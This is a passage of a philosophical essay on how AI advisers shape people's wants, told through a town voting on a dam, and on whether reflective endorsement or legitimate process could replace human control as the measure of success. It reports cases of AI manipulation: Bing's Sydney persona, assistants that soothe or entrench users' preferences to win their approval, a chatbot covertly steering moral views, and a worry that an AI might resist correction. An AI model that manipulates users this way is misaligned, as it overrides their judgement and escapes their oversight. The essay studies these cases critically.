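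Jedlička objects instead that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they leave out organised resistance, people's tendency to become more stubborn when pushed, and differences in how fast countries adopt technology. This seems a strong objection to the claim that the decline is inevitable. But people resist a change only if they notice it and dislike it, so the objection is weaker against a drift that people come to welcome.

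Some of Kulveit's readers doubted the analogy. One noted that there are now more than nine million Xhosa, and that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa brains to spread, yet haven't evolved to destroy the Xhosa. Another answered that such ideas would be indifferent to the Xhosa, not hostile, which seems the right reading of Kulveit's argument. Kulveit identifies a safeguard that AI could remove but doesn't establish how much harm would follow.

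### Learning from people who learned from you

AI systems also learn from the people they influence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this with one AI and a group of people who all estimate the same quantity, such as how much water a valley would hold. Each person combines her own measurements with the AI's estimate, which is based partly on everyone's opinions. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from their updated opinions and passes them back in its next estimate.

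Let *N* be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating an opinion as being as trustworthy as one's own. The group ends up confident of a false answer if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

When Qiu and colleagues ran the model with this product at 0.9, the group converged on the truth, but at 1.1 it settled on a false answer every time. They call the condition for this failure fairly weak, since with 100 people both weights only need to exceed 0.1.

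The condition is harder to meet if the AI gives each person less weight as the crowd grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge people tend to do. Suppose 100 people together count for as much as one opinion, so that λ₁ is 0.01. The product is then λ₂, and the group goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than themselves, which they probably do on some subjects.

The same formula applies to one person with a personal assistant. If Joan's chatbot takes her opinions entirely at face value (λ₁ = 1) and she gives its opinions one and a half times the weight of her own, the product is 1.5, and both become steadily more confident in something false. Qiu and colleagues therefore think personalising AI would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

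The model is about beliefs that can be true or false. No measurement would reveal the correct preference about a valley, so the proof doesn't apply directly to wants, although a similar loop could affect them. If an assistant learns that most people lean towards dams and tells users that sensible people favour dams, some of the rest may come to favour them too.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model and gave them opinions from Reddit on four topics. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On every topic, views bunched near one extreme. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority.

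Their evidence from real users is mixed. They studied WildChat, a record of more than 800,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. After each of three changes of model version, the trend turned downwards. The researchers don't know why, and call the evidence preliminary. People whose messages cover a narrower range of topics also don't necessarily want more similar things.

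### Is everyone starting to sound alike?

Controlled experiments give the clearest evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes several. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays varied less from one another when people wrote them with a language model. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar, and Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence in brainstorming. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) adds that AI support can pull culturally distinct ways of writing towards the styles a model represents more strongly.

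It is much harder to show that whole societies are converging. Researchers often convert texts into lists of numbers called embeddings and calculate their average similarity, but *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that this measure rates longer texts as more alike. An earlier study by Liu had found that conservatives on Reddit began to sound more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while liberals changed much less. But the conservatives' average comment had shrunk from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81 per cent of the difference between the two groups remained.

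The difference disappeared when length was properly controlled. The two camps had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, but this stopped before ChatGPT's release. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, an apparent convergence after ChatGPT also reflected the length of the answers.

Claims about the models themselves need similar care. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that it compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, so much of the similarity came from answering the same question. Some similarity remained after they accounted for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

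AI can make people's work on a particular task more alike, but nobody has shown that it has made a society's wants more alike. The experiments mostly measure essays and stories, and similar writing need not mean similar wants, because two people can use the same phrases to ask for opposite things.

### Voters who follow their leaders

People who fear that AI will replace a million separate opinions with a few may be overestimating how many separate opinions there are now. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same voters to test whether people choose politicians for their policies. He found that voters who learned where the candidates stood seldom moved towards the one they agreed with. More often they kept their candidate and adopted that candidate's position, as many Americans did in 2000 when George W. Bush and Al Gore argued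 about investing Social Security money in the stock market. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), similarly argue that most people's party loyalties come from their social identities, and that many of their policy views then come from the party.

If that is right, the effective number of independent opinions in a democracy was already small on many issues, and the problem of shaped wants is older than AI. It would be unfair to judge AI's influence against an imaginary electorate in which everyone works out their own view of pension funds.

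But parties differ from a shared AI adviser in ways that matter for control. Their leaders usually oppose each other in public, so each side's influence counters the other's. Voters know that a party wants their support and roughly what it stands for. Lenz also found that voters judge politicians on performance, especially on the economy, so a leader whose policies go badly can lose the followers who adopted those policies. People who ask an assistant about a reservoir may have chosen it for help with spreadsheets, and they have no similar record for judging its politics.

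AI could also work through the older kind of influence. If voters take their views from two party leaders, and both leaders' staff consult the same system, it can change the views of millions of people by changing the advice it gives to a few dozen. The parties would still disagree about many things, but they might no longer disagree about the dam. On balance, AI looks like a larger case of an old problem, with the important difference that one source could influence both sides at once.

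### Would competition help?

If people used several AI systems with different tilts, many of the tilts would cancel out. Suppose the million voters are split evenly among five systems, and the correlation between the opinions of two users of the same system is still 0.01. If the opinions of users of different systems are uncorrelated, the average correlation falls to 0.002 and the effective number of opinions rises from about 100 to about 500. But if the correlation between users of different systems is 0.008, because the systems mostly share the same tilts, the effective number rises only to about 119.

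Rival AI systems may well be tilted in the same direction. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes the worry about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many people rely on one underlying model and so make correlated decisions. Competing products can run on the same model, and different models can learn from the same text. Sahoo gives the example of Sydney, an emotional and manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. After articles about it spread online, researchers could easily get other companies' models to behave the same way.

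Competition could also encourage flattery, because users tend to prefer assistants that agree with them. If each person's assistant supported their initial leaning, opinions would become less correlated and the electorate would regain much of its control, even though AI had influenced every voter.

Competition probably helps most when the same person hears from systems that disagree. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles might expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one general assistant, but might also distract them. One reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* was more hopeful about public debate. He argued that even if groups that favour human interests paid for only 1 per cent of AI-generated content, that might be enough to make their content about as engaging as the rest, and people could then choose what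 appealed to them more. This depends on people coming across both kinds. A resident who asks one assistant about the dam and also lets it choose her news may never learn that another assistant would have told her about the herons.

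## Could endorsement on reflection replace control as the standard of success?

Suppose the resident never hears about the herons and is happy with the dam for the rest of her life. Whether she controlled what happened to the valley depends on how she came to want a dam. We could instead ask whether she would approve of the dam if she knew what she had missed and had time to think. By this standard, a transition to advanced AI succeeds if people would endorse the result on reflection, regardless of who steered it.

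The proposal seems to avoid two problems with independence. It doesn't require imagining a world without AI, and it can be applied even though every want has a cause. It can also judge a whole outcome, whereas Christman's test examines the history of a single want. But someone has to decide whose approval counts. It could be the approval of the people who end up living with the result, of people as they are now, or of idealised people who know more and have thought for longer.

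### Approval by those who live with the result

A good reason to ask people afterwards is that they know what the outcome is like. Someone who dreads swimming lessons may be glad of them a year later. Kanwal and Tran include this kind of after-the-fact approval in their proposal for governing how AI systems change preferences. They judge a course of events by the preferences a person has at the end, and count it as endorsed if she wouldn't then prefer any readily available alternative.

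But an AI system can give people the preferences that lead them to approve of it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely pleased with the assistant, although her earlier self would have been horrified. An adviser that made residents love whatever the council built would also pass, so this standard can't detect self-ratifying control.

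Asking for approval later can still expose persuasion that wears off. An adviser might win residents over just long enough for them to vote for the dam, and they may regret it within a year. Kanwal and Tran note that designers could require approval over a period instead of just once, which would catch more of these cases. This requirement would still miss cases where the adviser keeps talking to people.

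Kanwal and Tran combine endorsement with their limit on how far a system may shift preferences, so they still need the baseline that endorsement seemed to make unnecessary. They also say a system mustn't make people's factual errors worse, but this wouldn't protect Alice if the assistant soothed her with carefully chosen truths.

### Should people today have a veto?

An AI system can't change what people wanted before it was switched on, so we might ask people as they are now whether they endorse the future it would create. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the future an AI was about to create and approve or reject it. The judge could stop the project but not steer it. If the judge said no, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts in all, because anyone who keeps trying designs until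 one gives a pleasing future is in effect choosing the future.

But he also asks whether people in the past should have a veto over later moral change. If Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, defenders of slavery would have hated its abolition, and he thinks most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects any good future to contain something that horrifies us, because moral views will keep improving.

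The danger of freezing values is greatest when an AI system pursues people's current approval. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie approves of and then serves those preferences permanently. If Charlie starts out approving of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because the chatbot may have entrenched his preferences by then.

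A veto locks in less, particularly if people use it to judge how later decisions will be made. An American in 1800 could have accepted that later generations would write their own laws, even if he would have detested those laws. Similarly, we could approve of a future in which our grandchildren decide for themselves without approving of everything they decide. But this gives up some protection. If AI systems shape our grandchildren's wants, we could approve of their right to choose without knowing whether their choices are good. The meaning of "now" also changes over time, since after ten years of AI advice, "people as they are now" will be people whom AI has already influenced.

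### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's own proposal rests on what a person would choose if they knew more, rather than on what they want now or will want later. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. We find it by asking which box Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

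*Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this to all of humanity. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it to protect others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so his extrapolated volition would be to let Steve live.

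The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough. Yudkowsky describes several things that would weaken the case for acting:

- **Spread:** the extrapolation gives unpredictable results, because a person might come to want any of several things.
- **Muddle:** a person's wishes contradict each other, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- **Distance:** it would be hard to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

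A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so agreement isn't a matter of simple majority. Yudkowsky also suggests that people's distant future selves should find it easier to forbid something than to command it. If those selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason not to destroy our cheesecakes, but a poor one for filling our lives with them. Within days he had changed this asymmetry from a rule of the original design to one that people might adopt later. The scheme is only a starting point, and its first task would be to work out what humanity wants to replace it with.

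This standard works well for some wants the adviser has shaped. If the adviser has lied about the national regulator, residents who knew more would no longer believe the lie. But if it has used true facts to make them care more about their bills and less about herons, learning more facts would not undo that. The extrapolation would start from residents as the adviser had left them, including their ideas about what sort of people they wish to be.

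The method doesn't guarantee a kind result either. Yudkowsky accepts that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refuses to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thinks that would amount to the programmers taking over the world. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, objects that Yudkowsky's standard of correctness is "volitional all the way down". Under that standard, an AI would deceive us if it concluded that idealised people would endorse some kindly deception. The paper proposes making honesty a fixed requirement, whatever people might want on reflection.

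### Which idealised self?

Yudkowsky expected that different starting definitions might lead to different results, which didn't worry him much as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, finds this much more troubling. Many people think that what is valuable for a person depends on what an ideal version of that person would value. This had been roughly Carlsmith's own best guess, but it leaves open which ideal version counts.

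Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that carry out computations he can't explain to the original Joe, and he considers it a terrible mistake to create happy puppies instead. He may have discovered something precious or turned into an alien. Carlsmith can't appeal to his own true values to find out which, because on this view the idealised self is supposed to determine what those values are.

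The order of reflection might matter too. Carlsmith suggests that people who read the same books and have the same experiences in a different order may end up with very different values. For example, an invented resident, Omar, weighs his concern for herons against his water bills. The weight he gives herons starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and he favours the wetland over the reservoir whenever it is above 0.5. A morning among the herons moves the weight halfway to 1, and a winter of high bills moves it halfway to 0. If the herons come first, the weight rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, so he wants the reservoir. If the bills come first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, so he wants the wetland.

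More time to reflect may not help. If the two experiences keep alternating with the same strength, Omar eventually swings between two-thirds and one-third forever, so his conclusion depends on when the reflection stops. If each experience has half the strength of the one before, he settles at about 0.58 if the herons came first and 0.42 if the bills came first. Even with unlimited reflection, his answer then depends on the order of his experiences, although he misses nothing in either order.

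Carlsmith finds a problem with each way of choosing between methods of reflection. Facts alone can't settle the choice, since a fully informed Omar still has to decide how much herons matter. Omar's present views about how to reflect may conflict or be wrong. To ask which method his idealised self would choose, we first need a method of idealising him. Almost any method could also lead Omar to approve of it. Someone who brainwashed him into loving paperclips could make him see the brainwashing as enlightenment, so Carlsmith thinks this kind of approval is too easy to get. Idealised approval can therefore fail in the same way as approval by the people who live with the result.

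Carlsmith thinks the paths might mostly converge, and adds that partial agreement may be enough, since hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes combining all the end points that humanity's reflection might reach and acting on whatever has the most coherent support among them. This would rule out poisoning the valley, which no version of Omar wants, but it would not settle whether the council should build the dam, because Omar's possible selves disagree and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each.

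In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests idealising people in small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next step. He thinks this works for the first few steps, when people are fixing obvious problems, but that they soon face hard questions about which changes are improvements. The method is also risky if an AI system proposes the steps, because the system could manipulate people gradually and still get their approval for each step.

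Carlsmith argues that people can't just discover their ideal selves and obey them. They can treat possible selves as advisers, but they must choose which to trust, and by choosing they partly create who they become. If that is right, idealised approval can't fully replace control, because it matters who makes those choices.

### Moving people towards their own conclusions

Even so, reflection might help separate good influence from bad. Byrnes considers the idea that an AI counsels someone when it moves her towards what she would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions, and manipulates her when it moves her away from that. This fits several cases that other tests got wrong. The hydrologist moves residents towards their own considered view, and so does an AI that exposes a developer's false claims, even though it changes what the residents would otherwise have wanted.

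Endorsement on reflection can serve as a standard only if reflection has a reasonably definite result. Byrnes wonders whether someone with infinite time to reflect would go mad, and how many people would arrive at true beliefs. Showing Omar the herons first counts as help on one path of reflection and harm on the other. A council could test whether order matters by giving several groups of residents the same evidence about the valley in different random orders. Reflection would have a definite enough result on that question if the groups reached similar conclusions, but not if their conclusions depended on the order.

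"Good conditions" also need a definition, and helpful conversation alone isn't enough. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to ask people for the reasons behind their moral ratings, offer considerations and invite them to reflect. They also instructed it to guide people in a chosen direction without ever telling them to change a rating. A participant could easily have mistaken this for ordinary help with thinking.

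If endorsement on reflection were the standard, an AI system would have to predict what people would endorse after reflecting. Current models are unreliable judges of such questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presented five models with the same moral trade-offs in two orders, and their rankings of principles differed in 26 of 30 comparisons. People show similar reversals, so models may have learned this weakness from them. Training can make models more consistent without improving their judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained to reward its own moral arguments changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of hard cases when the options swapped places, down from 14.3 per cent. But its verdict on a quarrel depended on who was telling the story almost as often as before, and it accepted users' framing slightly more often.

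Finally, the idea concerns only the direction of influence. A lie that moved Omar towards his considered view would count as counsel, so we would need a separate rule about honesty. Byrnes also doubts that anyone knows how to train an AI to care about something so abstract, and worries that such an AI might resist correction by people who hadn't yet reflected.

### Approving of a future one had no part in making

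Despite these difficulties, endorsement has advantages over control as a standard of success. A town can be fully in control and still do something it will bitterly regret, which would count as a failure under endorsement but not under control. Endorsement also leaves room for AI to help people outgrow their present values.

Endorsement on reflection also treats very different ways of reaching an outcome as equally good. Suppose the residents of one town argue about their valley for years, vote to make it a wetland and restore it. In another town, an AI correctly predicts that the residents would reach the same conclusion and restores the valley without asking them. If the residents of both towns would approve of the result on reflection, both cases count as successes. But the residents of the second town had no say in the decision, much like Natasha, whose guardians order her to go out on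 an evening when she would have gone out anyway.

A defender can reply that people may approve or disapprove of how an outcome came about, as well as of the outcome itself. If the residents care about having a say, they will object on reflection to the AI restoring the valley without giving them one. This is a fair reply, but it protects their say only as long as they would still value it. A system that gradually taught people not to mind being left out could win their later approval, and perhaps that of their idealised selves too, if the extrapolation started from values the system had already changed.

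Yudkowsky denies that his scheme would hand humanity's future to something external, because it would draw on people's own minds and be replaced by direct voting once they were wise enough. When a questioner objected that people would still be getting a solution from outside, he replied that the programmers and their donors were human. That hardly answers the objection for people who are neither. He also thought the system should neither argue with people nor show them its reasoning, in case they consulted it instead of working out their own philosophy. This might protect their independent thinking, but it would make the system's mistakes very hard to find.

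Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. He makes an exception for an extremely powerful AI, because he doesn't think it would help Fred to warn him about a disastrous wish and then grant it. The case for this exception is strongest when a mistake would be fatal, and it depends on the AI predicting what Fred would think much better than his friends can. In the valley example, an AI that expected residents to regret the dam could tell them so before the vote, explain why, and let them decide. They might still build it and come to regret it, as the AI expected.

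## Could a legitimate process replace control as the standard of success?

Residents who hear the AI's warning, build the dam anyway and come to regret it may still think the town decided fairly. A process or power has *legitimacy* when it gives people good reason to accept its results, including results they dislike. Since something always shapes people's wants, we could judge the process that shaped a want instead of asking where the want came from. By that standard, a transition to advanced AI would succeed if AI systems influenced people only through processes that those people had good reason to accept.

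But a system that shapes what people want can also shape what they accept. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a principle for cases like this, though he was thinking of political states.

### When power produces its own acceptance

Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, argues that a state has to justify its power to every person it claims authority over. Otherwise its rule is just one group terrorising another. The Spartans offered no justification to the Helots they had enslaved. They openly treated the Helots as enemies, and at one period new officials renewed a declaration of war on them. Most rulers instead tell their subjects that it would be wrong to fight back, and Williams thinks anyone who makes this claim owes a justification. But rulers can drill people into accepting a bad one, so under his *critical theory principle*, people's acceptance of a justification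 doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads this as a ban on a kind of circular reasoning. Suppose instructors teach people that their society is just and that the instructors are reliable. If those people ask how they know the instructors are reliable, they have only the instructors' word for it. Hana is in much the same position when she judges her tutor by the ideas about education that it taught her.

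The principle therefore applies to self-ratifying control. If the company that runs the town's adviser reports that 90 per cent of residents approve of it, and the adviser produced that approval, the figure doesn't help justify the company's power. The figure doesn't show that the adviser is bad either, but the company needs some other justification.

This requires much less than independence did, because it concerns only people's acceptance of a power, not everything they want. Even if the adviser persuaded residents to want the dam, they may still have good reasons of their own for accepting the adviser, such as a yearly check of its answers by outside engineers. Nobody has to work out what residents would have wanted done with the valley without the adviser's influence.

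Williams was writing about coercion, but an adviser can't send anyone to prison. Aytac notes that Williams used the word broadly enough to cover indoctrination, but schools that indoctrinate are still backed by force, since the state can take children from parents who refuse to send them. No such threat backs a chatbot that people choose to use. We could extend the principle to any power to shape wants, because justifying a power by the wants it has shaped is just as circular without a threat.

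A drawback of the extension is that people's acceptance of a state can fail Williams's test even when the state hasn't dominated them. Aytac argues that this happens when people accept a state because they identify with its rulers, and that shared identity depends on how the state treats some third group. Similarly, if people have become fans of an AI company, their acceptance is poor evidence that its power is justified, but that doesn't prove the company has wronged them.

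Williams saw a further difficulty in deciding what counts as "produced by". In an earlier book, he discussed people who discover that somebody's power is the *sole* reason they accept a moral claim. If the test is whether power is the sole reason, an adviser could pass it by also giving accurate train times, which would give residents a second reason to approve of it. But if any contribution of power to acceptance counted, no state that runs schools could be legitimate.

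An intermediate threshold might require that the approval would survive without the influence. Suppose 80 per cent of residents want to renew the adviser's contract. Their approval would meet this threshold if 65 per cent would still want to renew it if the adviser had said nothing about itself, but not if only 40 per cent would. This brings back a baseline, but a much narrower one, which a company could estimate by giving randomly chosen towns an adviser that declines to discuss itself. The comparison would still miss the adviser's influence on residents who approve of it for getting them a dam that it led them to want.

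### Politicians shape wants too

Democracies have never simply carried out preferences that voters formed on their own. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, by the political theorist Lisa Disch (2011), starts from research showing that people's preferences depend heavily on context. That finding troubles anyone who expects a democracy to respond to what voters already want. Disch faults that expectation rather than mass democracy.

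In a 2022 Democracy Paradox podcast interview, *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*, Disch gives the example of lead in petrol. Most Americans in the 1970s gave it little thought, but other people thought about it for them and persuaded them to pay more for unleaded. She says that we want to control our representatives but also want them to be creative, bringing out things in us that we hadn't imagined. A good representative is supposed to defer to her constituents' wishes while trying to change those wishes.

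If representatives help to form preferences, a match between policy and opinion is weak evidence that a democracy is working. Disch proposes judging representation by its *reflexivity*, roughly how far the whole system invites objections and responds to them. She told Gentile Fusillo (2022), in *Seeing Like a Representative*, that she would also ask which groups a system mobilises and which it marginalises. This question helps with a case the counterfactual account handled badly. If the adviser never mentions herons, the wetland may have no supporters to complain, but we can still see that the town's main source of advice mobilises one possible group and not the other.

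Her view makes it harder to say what bad representation is. On the traditional view, a good representative reflects something that already exists in the people being represented. Hayat (2019), in *Representation as Proposition*, observes that this test no longer works if representing people helps to create them as a group. He suggests asking whether they can judge, criticise or reject what others say in their name. Suppose the adviser tells the council that the residents are practical people who care mainly about their bills. That would be acceptable only as a suggestion that residents hear about and can correct.

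Hayat recognises that this leaves open where people get the ability to answer back. Residents who ask the adviser whether its description of them is fair may never use that ability. It helps that people already have some sense of who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes Thomas Fossen's view that a group can exist before anyone represents it and still be partly formed by being represented. The residents lived in the valley and had water bills before the adviser arrived, and they would find some descriptions of themselves absurd.

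Disch does think that leaders can manipulate people. She says that American and British leaders had already agreed to invade Iraq when they staged a search for weapons, so that the war would look like the result of an investigation. A council could do the same by deciding on the dam and then inviting residents to spend six months discussing it with an AI. Residents would be free to object, but their objections couldn't change the decision.

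None of this gives an AI adviser the same licence as a politician, who has public opponents and must face re-election. Disch's argument shows only that shaping people's wants doesn't by itself make a power illegitimate.

### Power that nobody has used yet

Pettit's non-domination concerns what others could do to a person's options at will, and we can extend it to what they could do to her wants. But interference isn't always domination. In *Freedom as non-domination*, McBride (2015) gives the example of a law against arbitrary dismissal, which restricts employers without putting them at anyone's mercy, as long as the state's own power isn't arbitrary. Pettit therefore puts great weight on courts and other means of contesting power.

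On this view, a power to shape wants counts even if nobody uses it, but Williams's principle applies only once a power has produced some acceptance. Suppose the adviser gives balanced answers for years, but the company could change the adviser's aim at any time and swing the vote by 0.90. Throughout those years, the town depends on the company's goodwill. A council that took this seriously would measure how far the adviser could tilt a vote and regulate it accordingly, without waiting for proof that it had tilted one.

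The ability to persuade people can't be the only test of domination, because every eloquent neighbour would meet it. A retired engineer may be very persuasive about flood risk, but other residents can read the same flood records and argue with her. They can't challenge an AI company's training choices in the same way, because they never see them.

In his earlier work, Pettit called interference arbitrary when it didn't track the interests of the people affected. That standard is unreliable if the adviser has changed what residents think their interests are. The right to object should therefore extend beyond satisfied users to people the adviser hasn't persuaded, and to downstream farmers who have never used it but will be affected by the dam.

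Several writers apply non-domination to digital technology. Maas, in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that non-domination best explains what is wrong with the uncontrolled power of online platforms. Aytac (2022), in *Digital Domination*, holds that social media companies dominate people as citizens, because the companies can partly dictate the terms on which people take part in public debate. A 2025 paper with the same main title argues that advertising and social media algorithms limit freedom by shaping how people think and behave, even without directly interfering with them. It proposes giving people ways to hold the more powerful party to account. Ruan adds, citing Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, that efficiency can't substitute for democratic legitimacy. By that standard, saving the town money on roads doesn't give an adviser the right to steer the vote on the valley.

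### Conditions that a town could fail

These arguments suggest five conditions for a legitimate process. The table applies them to the town.

| Condition | The town meets it if | The town fails it if |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed influence | Residents can find out what the adviser favours and how strongly it moves people | They learn only that they are talking to an AI |
| Rival sources | Most residents also hear from people or systems that lean the other way | Every adviser on offer has the same tilt |
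| Real exit | A resident can take her records to a competitor, and the town can end the contract | Leaving means losing ten years of records |
| Periodic review, with power to reverse | The town votes on the adviser every few years, and votes twice before doing anything irreversible | The council floods the valley a week after the vote |
| No shaper judges its own case | People whom the company didn't choose run the review | Residents ask the adviser whether to keep it |

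The philosopher Seth Lazar supports the first condition in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*. He argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those with power over them use it legitimately and with proper authority, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, including the computational tools behind them. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that transparency can leave citizens dependent on experts to interpret what the powerful disclose, and wants explanations designed for public scrutiny instead. The experiment with sponsored books, where disclosure had no clear effect, supports her caution. Disclosure probably helps most when it reaches someone who can act on it, such as a rival company or a local reporter.

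Residents need to be able to stop using the adviser collectively as well as individually. A resident who stops on her own may protect her own wants, but the town still gets the dam if nearly everyone else keeps using the adviser.

A second vote would deal with persuasion that wears off. Suppose 54 per cent of residents vote for the dam, and 10 of those points are due to the adviser's persuasion. The town then waits a month, during which the adviser doesn't discuss the valley. In the experiments with GPT-4o, roughly 40 per cent of the change in attitudes remained after a month. If the same held here, support would fall to 48 per cent and the dam would lose the second vote. A month's delay is a small burden by comparison, but it would do little about wants that an adviser had built up over twenty years.

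Breaches of the last condition can look like routine administrative work. MINT Lab, Lazar's research group, mentions that the British government was considering using language models to summarise and analyse submissions to public consultations. If a consultation were about AI, the submissions a model summarised could include complaints about that model.

The group also describes a paper in which Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue that language models should be kept out of formal democratic decisions but can strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. Keeping them out of formal decisions seems right, but the town shows why their use in the informal sphere needs conditions. The town's adviser works entirely in that sphere and still determines the result of the vote.

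Today's assistants meet some of these conditions, since users can usually switch to a competitor, but users have much less say over what a company trains its assistant to favour.

### A fair process with a bad result

Suppose the town meets all five conditions, votes for the dam twice, and finds after ten years that the dam was a mistake. The decision was still legitimate. The residents have lost a wetland, but nobody took the choice from them, and those who voted against the dam had a fair chance to win.

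It would be different if the dam were unsafe and the council left the families below it unprotected. Williams requires a justification that can be offered to each person, and he thinks a state can't justify its power to people it leaves without basic protection. A fair vote count wouldn't give these families that justification. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, similarly argues that designing and managing the systems through which people deal with one another is a form of governing, so it has to respect limits on its aims as well as its procedures. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* reports Lazar's view that power must be used both for the right purpose and in the right way.

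Legitimacy can't be the only standard of success for a transition to advanced AI. If humanity voted fairly for a project that killed everyone, nobody would be left with a reason to accept the result. At most, legitimacy could replace the requirement that humanity stay in control, but humanity's survival would still be required.

### Voting to let AI form people's wants

A harder case is one in which people use a legitimate process to give up their part in forming their own wants. Suppose the residents are tired of quarrelling. After a year of open debate, with advisers on both sides, 70 per cent vote to let an AI system cultivate their wants so that they live together contentedly. The system does this well. Five years later 88 per cent vote to renew the arrangement, and five years after that 97 per cent do.

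The first vote met every condition. Under Williams's principle, extended to the shaping of wants, the later votes don't count because the system produced the approval they express. So only the first vote justifies the arrangement, and that justification weakens over time. Children who grew up under the system never took part in that vote, and the adults who did may no longer be able to reconsider.

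Refusing to let people make this choice seems paternalistic, since they understood and debated it, and many had good reasons. We also let people entrust their judgement to others. A patient agrees to an anaesthetic, and a novice enters a monastery knowing that it will change what she cares about. But the patient wakes up and can complain about the surgeon. The novice takes temporary vows before permanent ones, and if she leaves, she returns to a world that the monastery didn't shape.

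The town could copy those safeguards. It could approve the system for a trial period, bar it from influencing what people think of the arrangement, exempt children, and require everyone to live without it for some months before each renewal. If the residents still wanted it, their approval would count for much more. An irrevocable version seems illegitimate even if everyone votes for it, because it leaves them and their children no way to withdraw their acceptance later. This objection doesn't require claiming to know better than the residents how they should live.

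The safeguards become less reliable the longer the system runs. After a generation, a few months without it may not undo its influence. It would also be hard to bar the system from influencing people's views on whether to keep it, since teaching them to value harmony above argument already shapes those views.

### Control over the process

The five conditions depend heavily on what would happen if people wanted something different. Disclosure is useful because residents who disliked what they learned could respond. A review is worth holding only if the contract would end when residents wanted it to. The conditions therefore apply the counterfactual account of control to the process that shapes wants instead of to the valley. McBride sees something similar in Pettit's recent work, where an idea like collective self-rule does more to explain which interference dominates people.

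Legitimacy still adds something, because each resident can demand the justification Williams describes, whereas a town as a whole can have control even if a bare majority always gets its way. That demand can also be met where people have little direct control. For example, residents may have good reason to accept a court's ruling that none of them could have changed.

But what residents want from the process is as open to influence as what they want for the valley. An adviser could leave their views on dams alone and gradually convince them that reviews are a waste of time. It might even change their idea of what counts as a justification. Williams thought this depends on what makes sense to people in their own time and place, so rule by AI might make sense to people whose culture AI had largely written.

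So the original problem returns on a smaller scale. The town has to protect people's judgement of each system from that system's influence, but it doesn't have to protect every want or find people whom nothing has influenced. Residents reviewing one adviser can rely on their neighbours and on competing advisers, and can still consult that adviser when they review its competitors.

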